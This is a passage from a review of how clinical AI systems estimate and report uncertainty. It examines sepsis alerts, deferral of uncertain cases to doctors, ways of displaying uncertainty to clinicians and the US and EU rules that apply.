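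| Patients who received the full recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
| Average change in organ failure score over 72 hours | 3.71 | 3.71 | 3.56 |

The actual death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than forecast, a relative reduction of 17%, or about 22 fewer deaths. It was just below the forecast's 95% interval of 9.8% to 13.0%.

Only 0.8 points of this effect are an observed fall in mortality. The other 1.1 points come from the statistical model's forecast that mortality would otherwise have risen. That forecast may be right, since the five months began in December and sepsis outcomes tend to be worse in winter, but there was no comparison group to confirm it. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Boussina and colleagues say that no other quality improvement programme ran at the same time, but months of preparation and training for the alert could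 also have made staff more watchful for sepsis.

The definition of sepsis is another possible source of bias. Patients counted as septic only if they had a blood culture, at least four days of intravenous antibiotics and signs of organ failure. An alert that prompts doctors to test and treat more people could add milder cases to this group, which would lower its death rate without saving anyone. The number of septic patients did rise, from 7.2 a day to 7.9, but their severity scores and blood lactate at the onset of sepsis were about the same in both periods, which suggests that any bias from this was small.

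The study also left out patients who turned out not to have sepsis, so it can't show how many of them received unnecessary antibiotics. And it compared COMPOSER with no alert, so it didn't isolate the effect of the "indeterminate" option. A version of the model that always gave a prediction might have saved as many lives, or fewer if the extra false alarms had led nurses to ignore its alerts.

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) reviews two randomised trials of sepsis alerts, including one in Thailand in which an alert raised the share of septic patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. A similar trial could compare COMPOSER with and without the outlier test. The model is now a commercial product, supplied by Clairyon according to SEQSTER's June 2026 press release, *A Race Against Time*. The press release calls the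 17% reduction in deaths "proven", but a before-and-after study cannot prove that the model caused the reduction.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a second step that the San Diego team added in 2024 for uncertain predictions. Scores above 0.75 still triggered an alert. For scores between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model called Mixtral extracted signs and symptoms from the patient's clinical notes, and a separate calculation used these to rank sepsis against conditions that resemble it. In these cases, the system raised an alert only if sepsis was among the five most likely conditions and the language model found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

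| | COMPOSER alone | With the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier patients (1,746): septic patients detected | 72.9% | 72.1% |
| Earlier patients: alerts that were correct | 22.6% | 52.9% |
| New patients (754): septic patients detected | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| New patients: alerts that were correct | 25.1% | 58.2% |

The share of alerts that were correct more than doubled, and detection hardly changed. The result held for patients who arrived after deployment. A language model identifying sepsis from the notes without COMPOSER's score detected only 34.4% of septic patients.

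In this system, "high uncertainty" means a score near the threshold, which follows the logic of Chow's rule and doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty. The system works because the notes contain information that the first model wasn't given. The main doubt is that the alert may partly repeat what clinicians already think, since it depends on a suspicion of infection in notes they wrote. The test on new patients lasted six weeks and measured the alerts' accuracy, not survival.

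### Deferring to doctors

To find out whether deferral helps, researchers have to count the doctors' mistakes as well as the software's. Konuk, Welch and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation*, did this for ultrasound images of ovarian tumours. They used 17,119 images from 3,652 patients at 20 centres. About 14 of the 66 participating doctors assessed each examination. The software's answer stood if its certainty was above a threshold, and otherwise the doctors' assessment replaced it.

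The team measured performance by the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. At the best threshold, every combination of software and doctors did better than either alone. For images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, the F1 score rose by about 4% while doctors read only a quarter of the cases. Sending doctors more cases than the best threshold required made the results worse.

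Much depends on finding that threshold. For each model, the table compares the F1 score on all cases with the average F1 score across all thresholds at which the model answers at least half of them. The averages are calculated from the areas that Konuk and colleagues report. SVGD trains the members of an ensemble jointly so that they differ.

| Model | Familiar hospitals, alone | Familiar, with doctors | Unseen hospitals, alone | Unseen, with doctors |
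|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.793 | 0.788 | 0.723 | 0.736 |
| Ensemble | 0.787 | 0.780 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
| SVGD | 0.741 | 0.776 | 0.729 | 0.748 |

On average, deferral did not improve the ensemble's score at unseen hospitals and slightly reduced it at familiar ones. A hospital that picked its threshold carelessly might gain nothing from the doctors' extra work. Konuk and colleagues told the paper's reviewers that a threshold chosen on validation data worked almost as well as the best one at familiar hospitals. At unseen hospitals, that threshold sent too few cases to doctors, although doctors and software together still outperformed either alone. They recommend collecting a small set of local cases to reset the threshold.

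The ensemble had the best score at unseen hospitals because it was the better classifier, not because it was better at selecting cases to defer. Its certainty separated right from wrong answers about as well (AUROC 0.752) as the single network's (0.760), which came from predicted probabilities alone. This fits Tan and colleagues' finding that the mean prediction is a better guide than the variance when choosing which negative eye scans to check. Konuk and colleagues trained the members of their ensemble to differ from one another, so ordinary ensembles might perform slightly differently.

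One peer reviewer objected that doctors normally make the final decision in cancer care even when the software's uncertainty is low. A more realistic test would show them the software's answer and let them overrule it. The doctors in this study also made their assessments independently of the software, and they might read an image differently if they knew it had been passed to them because the software's uncertainty was high.

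In *Comparative assessment of uncertainty-aware deep learning methods for atherosclerosis risk stratification*, Sarafi, Ganitidis and colleagues (2025) compared Monte Carlo dropout with an ensemble of three networks for identifying people at high cardiovascular risk from ultrasound images of the carotid artery in the neck. They trained the models on images from one collection, then tested them on 87 images from a hospital in Athens and 780 breast scans.

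| AUROC | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting risk, all test images | 0.595 | 0.649 |
| Predicting risk, uncertain images removed | 0.647 | 0.755 |
| Predicting risk, Athens hospital | 0.626 | 0.467 |
| Identifying wrong answers, Athens hospital | 0.547 | 0.445 |
| Recognising images as coming from Athens | 0.793 | 0.787 |
| Recognising breast scans | 0.959 | 0.764 |

Removing uncertain images helped the ensemble most on familiar data. The paper doesn't report how many images this removed, so readers can't weigh the improvement against the extra work for doctors. In Athens, the ensemble's predictions were worse than chance, and its uncertainty estimates were also worse than chance at identifying its errors. A hospital there that deferred the ensemble's most uncertain cases would have kept answers with more errors than a random selection.

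Both methods detected that the Athens images were different. This suggests that uncertainty could also be used to switch the software off for a whole hospital when too many of its patients look unfamiliar, instead of deferring patients one at a time. The comparison between dropout and the ensemble is less informative because they used different networks, and the ensemble's uncertainty was the entropy of its average prediction, not the disagreement between its members.

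### What deferral costs

Reviewers have limited time. In a full 20-bed emergency department, an hourly model makes 480 readings a day. If 15% of them are indeterminate, as they were for COMPOSER's patients without sepsis, that is 72 a day, compared with about eight alerts a day across both San Diego departments. No hospital could ask a nurse to investigate them all. A fixed threshold also defers more cases when unfamiliar patients arrive, so the workload rises just as the software becomes less useful. A hospital could instead fix the number of reviews and use them for the patients with the highest value of information, but it would then have to accept automatic answers for some doubtful cases.

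A review can also delay treatment. Reviewing patient B's case reduces expected harm by at most 0.09 units. If waiting adds 0.3 units of harm for a patient who later has the event, then at a 30% risk it adds 0.09 units of expected harm, and the review has no net benefit. In San Diego's emergency departments, COMPOSER's alarms came a median of 2.1 hours before the first order for antibiotics, so one indeterminate reading could use up almost half of that time. In an emergency, it may be better to start a safe treatment first and ask for a second opinion while the treatment takes effect.

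Deferral may fall unevenly on different groups of patients. Any method that measures a lack of data can be expected to defer more patients from groups that are rare in the training records. If a system defers 10% of 900 patients from a majority group and 40% of 100 from a minority, the overall rate of 13% conceals the difference. If deferral leads to a prompt examination by a specialist, the minority patients may benefit. If it leads to a longer wait or no alert, they get less from the system than the majority. COMPOSER's outlier test takes account of missing measurements, so people who have had fewer tests may be more likely to get no answer. The main article reports the rates of indeterminate answers by ward and by whether the patient had sepsis, but not by sex or ethnic group.

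The reviewer may also know no more than the model. Chow's rule in its simplest form assumes that a refusal has a fixed cost, but a doctor's error rate varies from case to case. Deferral makes sense only if

cost of the review + expected cost of the doctor's mistakes < expected cost of the model's mistakes

for that patient. Konuk and colleagues found that doctors, too, made more mistakes on the images about which the software was uncertain. If the model would be wrong about 30% of such cases and the doctor about 35%, deferring them adds both work and errors. For a patient with a very rare disease, the doctor on duty may never have seen a similar case either. A system could then do better to request a particular test or a specialist at another hospital, provided its designers have worked out in advance which one would supply the missing information. Even a well-designed rule also relies on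 clinicians responding to the request as its designers expected.

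## What happens to uncertainty estimates in clinical use?

Researchers have published many ways to estimate the uncertainty of predictions for individual patients, but few have tested what clinicians do with the estimates. Their experiments are small, and several measure working time or reported trust instead of the quality of care. They give little evidence that clinicians make better decisions when they can see how uncertain a prediction is.

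### How often does an estimate reach a clinician?

For *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare* (2022), Loftus, Shickel and colleagues searched three medical databases for work on deep learning and uncertainty and kept 30 studies of adequate quality. Of these, 24 dealt with medical images and six with other data, such as health records. Most of the 30 used Monte Carlo dropout. The studies had rarely used uncertainty estimates to help patients and clinicians decide when to trust a model, so the reviewers discussed this as a future application.

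Three years later, Lechuga López and colleagues listed 94 open clinical datasets that researchers use to develop and evaluate uncertainty methods, but wrote that the use of these methods in clinical applications "is not common practice". They cite one publication from 2019 and one from 2024 for this, so it is an expert judgement rather than a new count. Both reviews cover published research, and neither shows what share of marketed products report uncertainty for individual patients.

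The Epic Sepsis Model gives every patient a score, while COMPOSER, another sepsis product, can return "indeterminate". Some doctors think products that always give an answer are typical. In interviews for *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, physicians complained that AI tends to give an answer even where they would remain unsure or consider several possibilities. One radiologist said, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." This is an impression from practice, not an audit of products. The same physicians mostly judged software by its overall performance, such as its error rate and negative predictive value, which doesn't show whether the next patient is unusual.

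Any count of products that report uncertainty would also depend on how uncertainty is defined. If a predicted risk counts because it expresses aleatoric uncertainty, a large share of clinical software qualifies. Far fewer tools would qualify if they had to distinguish a well-supported 30% risk from a poorly supported one.

### What clinicians do with the estimate

The scoping review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found only two studies on the effect of telling clinicians how certain the software was. In one, this information improved diagnoses overall, but clinicians did worse when the software conveyed high certainty. In the other, explaining the software's reasoning when its certainty was low helped experts but not non-experts.

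Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) raise a similar concern about high certainty in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, which may be one of those two studies. They recruited 28 US clinicians, about 60% of them radiologists, to classify breast ultrasound images as healthy, benign or malignant. Each clinician judged ten images without the software, then ten more in each of four stages with it. In the first stage, the software suggested a diagnosis. In the second, it added a probability for each of the three options. The third also showed where the tumour might be, and the fourth marked areas of high and low confidence within the image. The software was 81% accurate overall.

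The team called a suggestion high-confidence if its probability was at least 90%, and low-confidence otherwise. They compared both kinds with the suggestions that came without probabilities.

| Outcome | No probabilities shown | Change with low confidence | Change with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (five-point scale) | 3.03 | −0.16 (p = 0.023) | +0.10 (p = 0.169) |
| Agreement (five-point scale) | 3.22 | −0.19 (p = 0.005) | +0.11 (p = 0.121) |
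| Diagnostic accuracy | 73.8% | −8.7 points (p = 0.675) | −1.5 points (p = 0.020) |

Clinicians trusted low-confidence suggestions less, agreed with them less and spent longer on them. According to the abstract, high confidence "substantially increased trust", but the increase was a tenth of a point and not statistically significant.

The accuracy figures probably contain an error. Rezaeian and colleagues report a significant drop of 1.5 points when the software's confidence was high, which they attribute to overreliance on its suggestions, and a non-significant drop of 8.7 points when its confidence was low. Both results can be right only if the second estimate is about 30 times less precise than the first, but for trust, agreement and time, the low-confidence and high-confidence estimates were almost equally precise. Two numbers were most likely swapped. If the coefficients were swapped,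 accuracy fell by 8.7 points when the software was confident, which would be a serious effect. If the p-values were swapped, the significant drop belongs to the low-confidence images and the evidence for overreliance disappears.

Correcting the table would not fix the study's design. Low-confidence images are probably harder to read, so clinicians might spend longer on them and make more mistakes whatever the screen shows. Everyone also went through the stages in the same order, which mixes the effect of the display with the effects of practice and fatigue. A stronger experiment would show the same images to two randomly chosen groups, with the probabilities visible to only one.

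The display also showed class probabilities rather than epistemic uncertainty. A network can assign 95% probability to a diagnosis even when the image is unlike any it was trained on, so the experiment can't show how clinicians would respond to a warning that a patient is unlike those in the training data.

Clinicians reported slightly more stress when they saw probabilities and a tumour location than when they saw only a diagnosis (a difference of 0.39 points on a five-point scale). Probabilities alone made no significant difference to stress, and none of the displays significantly changed how mentally demanding clinicians found the task.

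In prostate cancer radiotherapy, software can draw outlines on an MRI scan, and a doctor then corrects them before treatment. In *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI‐based auto‐segmentation*, Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues showed experienced radiation oncologists a map of the software's uncertainty. With the map, the doctors were less likely to edit regions of low uncertainty and could finish faster.

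This saves doctors time if the outlines in low-uncertainty regions are correct. If an outline there is wrong, the map directs attention away from the mistake. This could happen in practice, because the ensembles in earlier sections gave low uncertainty to some records made up almost entirely of random entries.

### Five experts and nine blood cells

Another experiment looked at whether clinicians need to know why a prediction is uncertain. Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, trained a second network to reconstruct a patient's data from the compressed version that the first network uses for its prediction. A poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar patient, as with the autoencoders that Meijerink and colleagues tested. Wang and colleagues then weighted each feature's reconstruction error by that feature's importance for the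 prediction:

uncertainty = Σ ω_j |x_j − x̂_j|

Here x_j is the patient's value for feature j, x̂_j is the reconstructed value, and the weights ω_j add up to 1. Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution, so the software can display the contributions as an explanation.

In their example, the model wrongly predicted lung cancer for a 71-year-old man who smoked and drank but was otherwise healthy. The uncertainty was 0.916, of which smoking contributed 0.48. After seeing this, an oncologist said that a yes-or-no entry for smoking was not enough and doctors needed to know how much the man smoked. The explanation led to a simple next step, asking the patient, which the score of 0.916 alone could not have suggested. But the formula identifies only features that are hard to reconstruct, and it took the oncologist's knowledge to see that more detail about smoking might help.

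Wang and colleagues tested the display on five medical experts, who each saw nine images of blood cells. Three images had correct predictions with low uncertainty, three had wrong predictions with high uncertainty, and three had wrong predictions with low uncertainty. The experts first saw the prediction and the uncertainty score and said how much they agreed. They then saw the explanation and said whether it had changed their confidence.

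Before seeing the explanation, the experts agreed with a wrong prediction in 12 of 30 responses. Wang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty scores alone are not enough to prevent overreliance. The experiment can't establish this, because it had no group without the score to show whether the score raised or lowered agreement with wrong predictions. Half of the 30 responses also concerned predictions with low uncertainty, where the score gave the experts reason to agree. The published total doesn't show how many of the 12 mistakes came from that half. If all of them did, the experts heeded every high score and the problem lay in the uncertainty estimate.

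The explanations generally raised experts' confidence in correct predictions and lowered it in wrong predictions with high uncertainty. The effect was mixed for wrong predictions with low uncertainty. In four responses, experts became more confident because the explanation matched their own reasons for doubt. They apparently took agreement about what was difficult in the image as a sign that the prediction was right.

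### Trust and reliance

In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, nine physicians made 270 evaluations of software-drawn outlines on MRI scans, with and without uncertainty information. With the information, their average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and their average review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. Trust rose most, from 2.8 to 3.7, among residents, the least experienced doctors.

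An average increase in trust isn't necessarily an improvement, because a useful display should raise trust in correct outlines and lower it in wrong ones. If half the outlines are wrong and trust rises by 0.6 for all of them, physicians are no better at telling which are wrong and are more likely to accept a mistake. The physicians also rated the outlines higher for quality when they saw the uncertainty information, although displaying uncertainty doesn't improve an outline. Their reviews may have been shorter because they concentrated on the doubtful regions or because they checked less.

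What clinicians say about trust can differ from what they do. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, clinicians reported less trust in some of the AI advice than in the Centor score, a checklist for strep throat. Yet they were more likely to agree with the AI. That study didn't test uncertainty displays, but it gives a reason to be careful with the tuberculosis results, because a doctor who reports a trust of 3.8 may not follow the software more often than one who reports 3.2.

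Studies of decisions avoid this problem but need more preparation. Researchers must know the right answer for each case, include cases where the software is wrong, and record the clinician's final decision. Rezaeian and colleagues did all three, while the tuberculosis figures cover ratings and time.

### Ways to show uncertainty

A screen can show the same estimate in quite different forms. The table gives four possibilities for patients A and B. The five networks gave both patients the same average risk but disagreed much more about one than the other.

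| Display | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | 30% (28% to 32%) | 30% (5% to 60%) |
| Verbal label | 30%, "sure" | 30%, "unsure" |
| Traffic light | 30%, green | 30%, red |
| Withheld prediction | 30% | "Indeterminate" |

An interval contains the most information. A clinician who would treat at 9.1% can see that A's whole range is above the threshold and that part of B's is below it. Fan (2025), in *Integrating Explainability and Uncertainty Estimation in Medical AI*, suggests intervals for predictions from health records and coloured overlays for medical images. Fan considers a single confidence score too opaque, because a surgeon may want to know whether the uncertainty comes from a poor image or from a lack of data on similar patients. Fan also thinks that explanations for patients should be reassuring, which could conflict with accuracy when the range is as wide as B's.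 Fan's suggestions are proposals rather than results from clinicians.

An uncertainty score of 0.6 means little to a clinician who doesn't know which scores are normal. *Decoding Uncertainty Quantification for Oncology* proposes showing the score next to the minimum, the maximum and the middle half of the scores in the training data. If the middle half of the training scores fell between 0.1 and 0.2, a clinician would recognise 0.6 as unusual. The comparison doesn't show whether an unusual score should change the treatment.

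Verbal labels are easier to read, but someone has to choose the boundaries between them. *Psychosis Prognosis Predictor* describes a model that predicts whether people with a first episode of psychosis will recover from their symptoms, and sorts its predictions into categories that include "unsure". The researchers calculated what would happen if clinicians ignored the "unsure" predictions, and then other doubtful categories too. Accuracy rose at each step, but fewer patients had a usable prediction. Leaving out risks close to 50% would be expected to raise accuracy somewhat, as in the earlier example of 300 patients. The calculation also assumes that clinicians would follow the labels exactly.

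Traffic lights simplify further, so one colour can have several causes. Red might mean that the patient is unlike anyone in the data, that a laboratory value is missing or that the networks disagree for no obvious reason. A doctor would respond differently to each. Red also usually stands for high risk in risk displays, so a red light showing uncertainty next to a 5% risk could confuse a reader in a hurry.

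Withholding the prediction prevents clinicians from relying on it, but it also removes information they could have used. At patient B's average risk of 30%, treatment still had the lower expected loss, but a doctor who sees only "indeterminate" wouldn't know this. Withholding makes more sense when the average is unreliable, for example when all five networks have extrapolated to 98% in a region with no training patients. But the networks then agree closely, so a system that relies on their disagreement would display the 98%.

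*Responsible Integration of AI in Cancer Genomics* (2026) warns that clinicians may ignore uncertainty information if it is too complex, inconsistent or badly integrated into their work, and then treat each output as either correct or incorrect. It recommends linking the estimate to clinically meaningful decision thresholds. This fits the earlier finding that disagreement is worth resolving only if it could change the decision. For example, a display could report that three of five networks favour treatment, which a busy doctor may find easier to use than a variance. None of the experiments described above compares such a display with an interval, a label or a colour.

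### A three-way reading

The scheme from Blattmann and colleagues, described earlier, offers clinicians more guidance than a colour. It distinguishes well-supported predictions, unfamiliar patients and familiar kinds of patient with mixed outcomes, and it is attractive because it links each reading to an action. But the team tested only the models and did not show clinicians the scores or the guidance.

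The scheme has no instruction for a patient whose predicted risk is both extreme and highly uncertain. Mean reversion should make this combination rare with a Gaussian process, but the ensemble and the Bayesian network in the prostate cancer experiment often produced it. A hospital that applied the three-way reading to an ordinary ensemble would therefore leave its doctors without guidance for many of the patients whose predictions are most uncertain.

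The advice for mixed outcomes is also too pessimistic. In the prostate cancer data, a patient in this group would have a well-supported risk of about 7%. Whether that leads to a clear treatment recommendation depends on the decision threshold, though Blattmann and colleagues say that none emerges. If the patient and his doctor would choose aggressive treatment only above 15%, a reliable 7% is a clear reason against it. Further review can also help, contrary to their advice, if it includes a test that reveals the outcome more directly.

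A fair test would give two groups of clinicians the same cases, including some from a real patient population missing from the training data. One group would see only the predicted risk, and the other would also see the uncertainty score and the guidance. The scheme would succeed if the second group made better decisions about the unfamiliar patients without losing time or accuracy on the rest.

### Whose values set the response?

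A display also needs a rule for how much uncertainty is too much, and patients may reasonably disagree about it. Birch, Creel, Jha and Plutynski (2022) argue in *Nature Medicine* that clinicians' response to the uncertainty AI systems report should depend on the patient's values.

The treatment threshold in the earlier formula depends on how much weight a patient gives to the harm of unnecessary treatment, and two people with the same disease can weigh it very differently. Men with prostate cancer, for example, may differ in how high a chance of incontinence they would accept to reduce their risk of dying from the disease.

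Suppose three people with different values receive the five predictions for patient D, which were 6%, 7%, 9%, 11% and 13%.

| Benefit relative to harm | Treatment threshold | Networks that favour treatment | Could a better estimate change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 20% | None of five | No |
| 10 to 1 | 9.1% | Two of five | Yes |
| 19 to 1 | 5% | All five | No |

The networks disagree by the same amount in each row, but only the second person has a reason to wait for a specialist's opinion. A manufacturer that flags all three cases, or none of them, in effect chooses one set of values for everybody. The table is based on the assumption that all three people care only about expected harm. Someone who especially dislikes unknown risks might want a second opinion in any of the cases.

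This argument is strongest for decisions that allow time for a conversation, such as whether to treat early prostate cancer. A sepsis alert may concern a confused or unconscious patient, and nurses can't ask about the patient's values before it sounds. A hospital also has to share its staff among patients, so it can't let each patient decide how many false alarms the nurses should investigate. In such cases, someone must choose a threshold in advance, but the choice still involves values, and the hospital should be able to explain it.

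Asking patients is also difficult, because a range makes a risk harder to explain. A doctor can avoid part of this problem by first asking which outcomes matter most to the patient, then checking whether the uncertainty could affect the choice. For two of the three people in the table, the doctor could leave out the range without changing the decision.

### What US and EU rules require

Blattmann and colleagues claim that medical device regulations and AI standards require only population-level evidence of calibration, discrimination and clinical validity. They cite the EU Medical Device Regulation of 2017, guidance from the same year by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and an international forum of regulators, and a 2024 FDA publication on methods for evaluating AI devices, but not the EU's AI Act. The 2024 publication has "uncertainty quantification" in its title, so the FDA is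 at least studying the subject. Blattmann and colleagues want regulators to evaluate uncertainty estimates for individual patients as well.

The Medical Device Regulation mostly supports their description. It requires diagnostic devices to be accurate, precise and stable enough for their purpose, and manufacturers must state the limits of that accuracy. They can base those limits on results from a group of patients. The requirement does not oblige the software to show a wider range for an unusual patient than for a typical one.

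The AI Act goes further for high-risk systems, requiring instructions that describe the system's accuracy and the circumstances that may affect it. It also requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limitations, stay alert to over-relying on it, interpret its output correctly and disregard it when necessary. These duties concern the use of individual predictions as well as average performance. An uncertainty estimate could help a manufacturer fulfil them, but the Act doesn't specifically require one.

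These duties are also not yet in force. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), amendments that took effect on 27 July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

US law exempts certain decision support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for individual recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. Software can show the basis for a recommendation without showing its uncertainty. For example, it could show the laboratory values behind a 30% risk but not that the training data included only ten similar patients.

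Blattmann and colleagues are therefore wrong that the rules require only population-level evidence, at least if the AI Act counts. But they are right that none of these provisions expressly requires an epistemic uncertainty estimate for each patient, which matters most here.

Such a requirement would be difficult to add because regulators can compare predicted risks with recorded outcomes but have no such record for epistemic uncertainty. To test the estimate, they could ask manufacturers to leave a real group of patients out of training and report how many of them the finished system flags, along with how many ordinary patients it flags by mistake. Manufacturers would also have to measure what clinicians do when they see the estimate to find out whether displaying it improves care.
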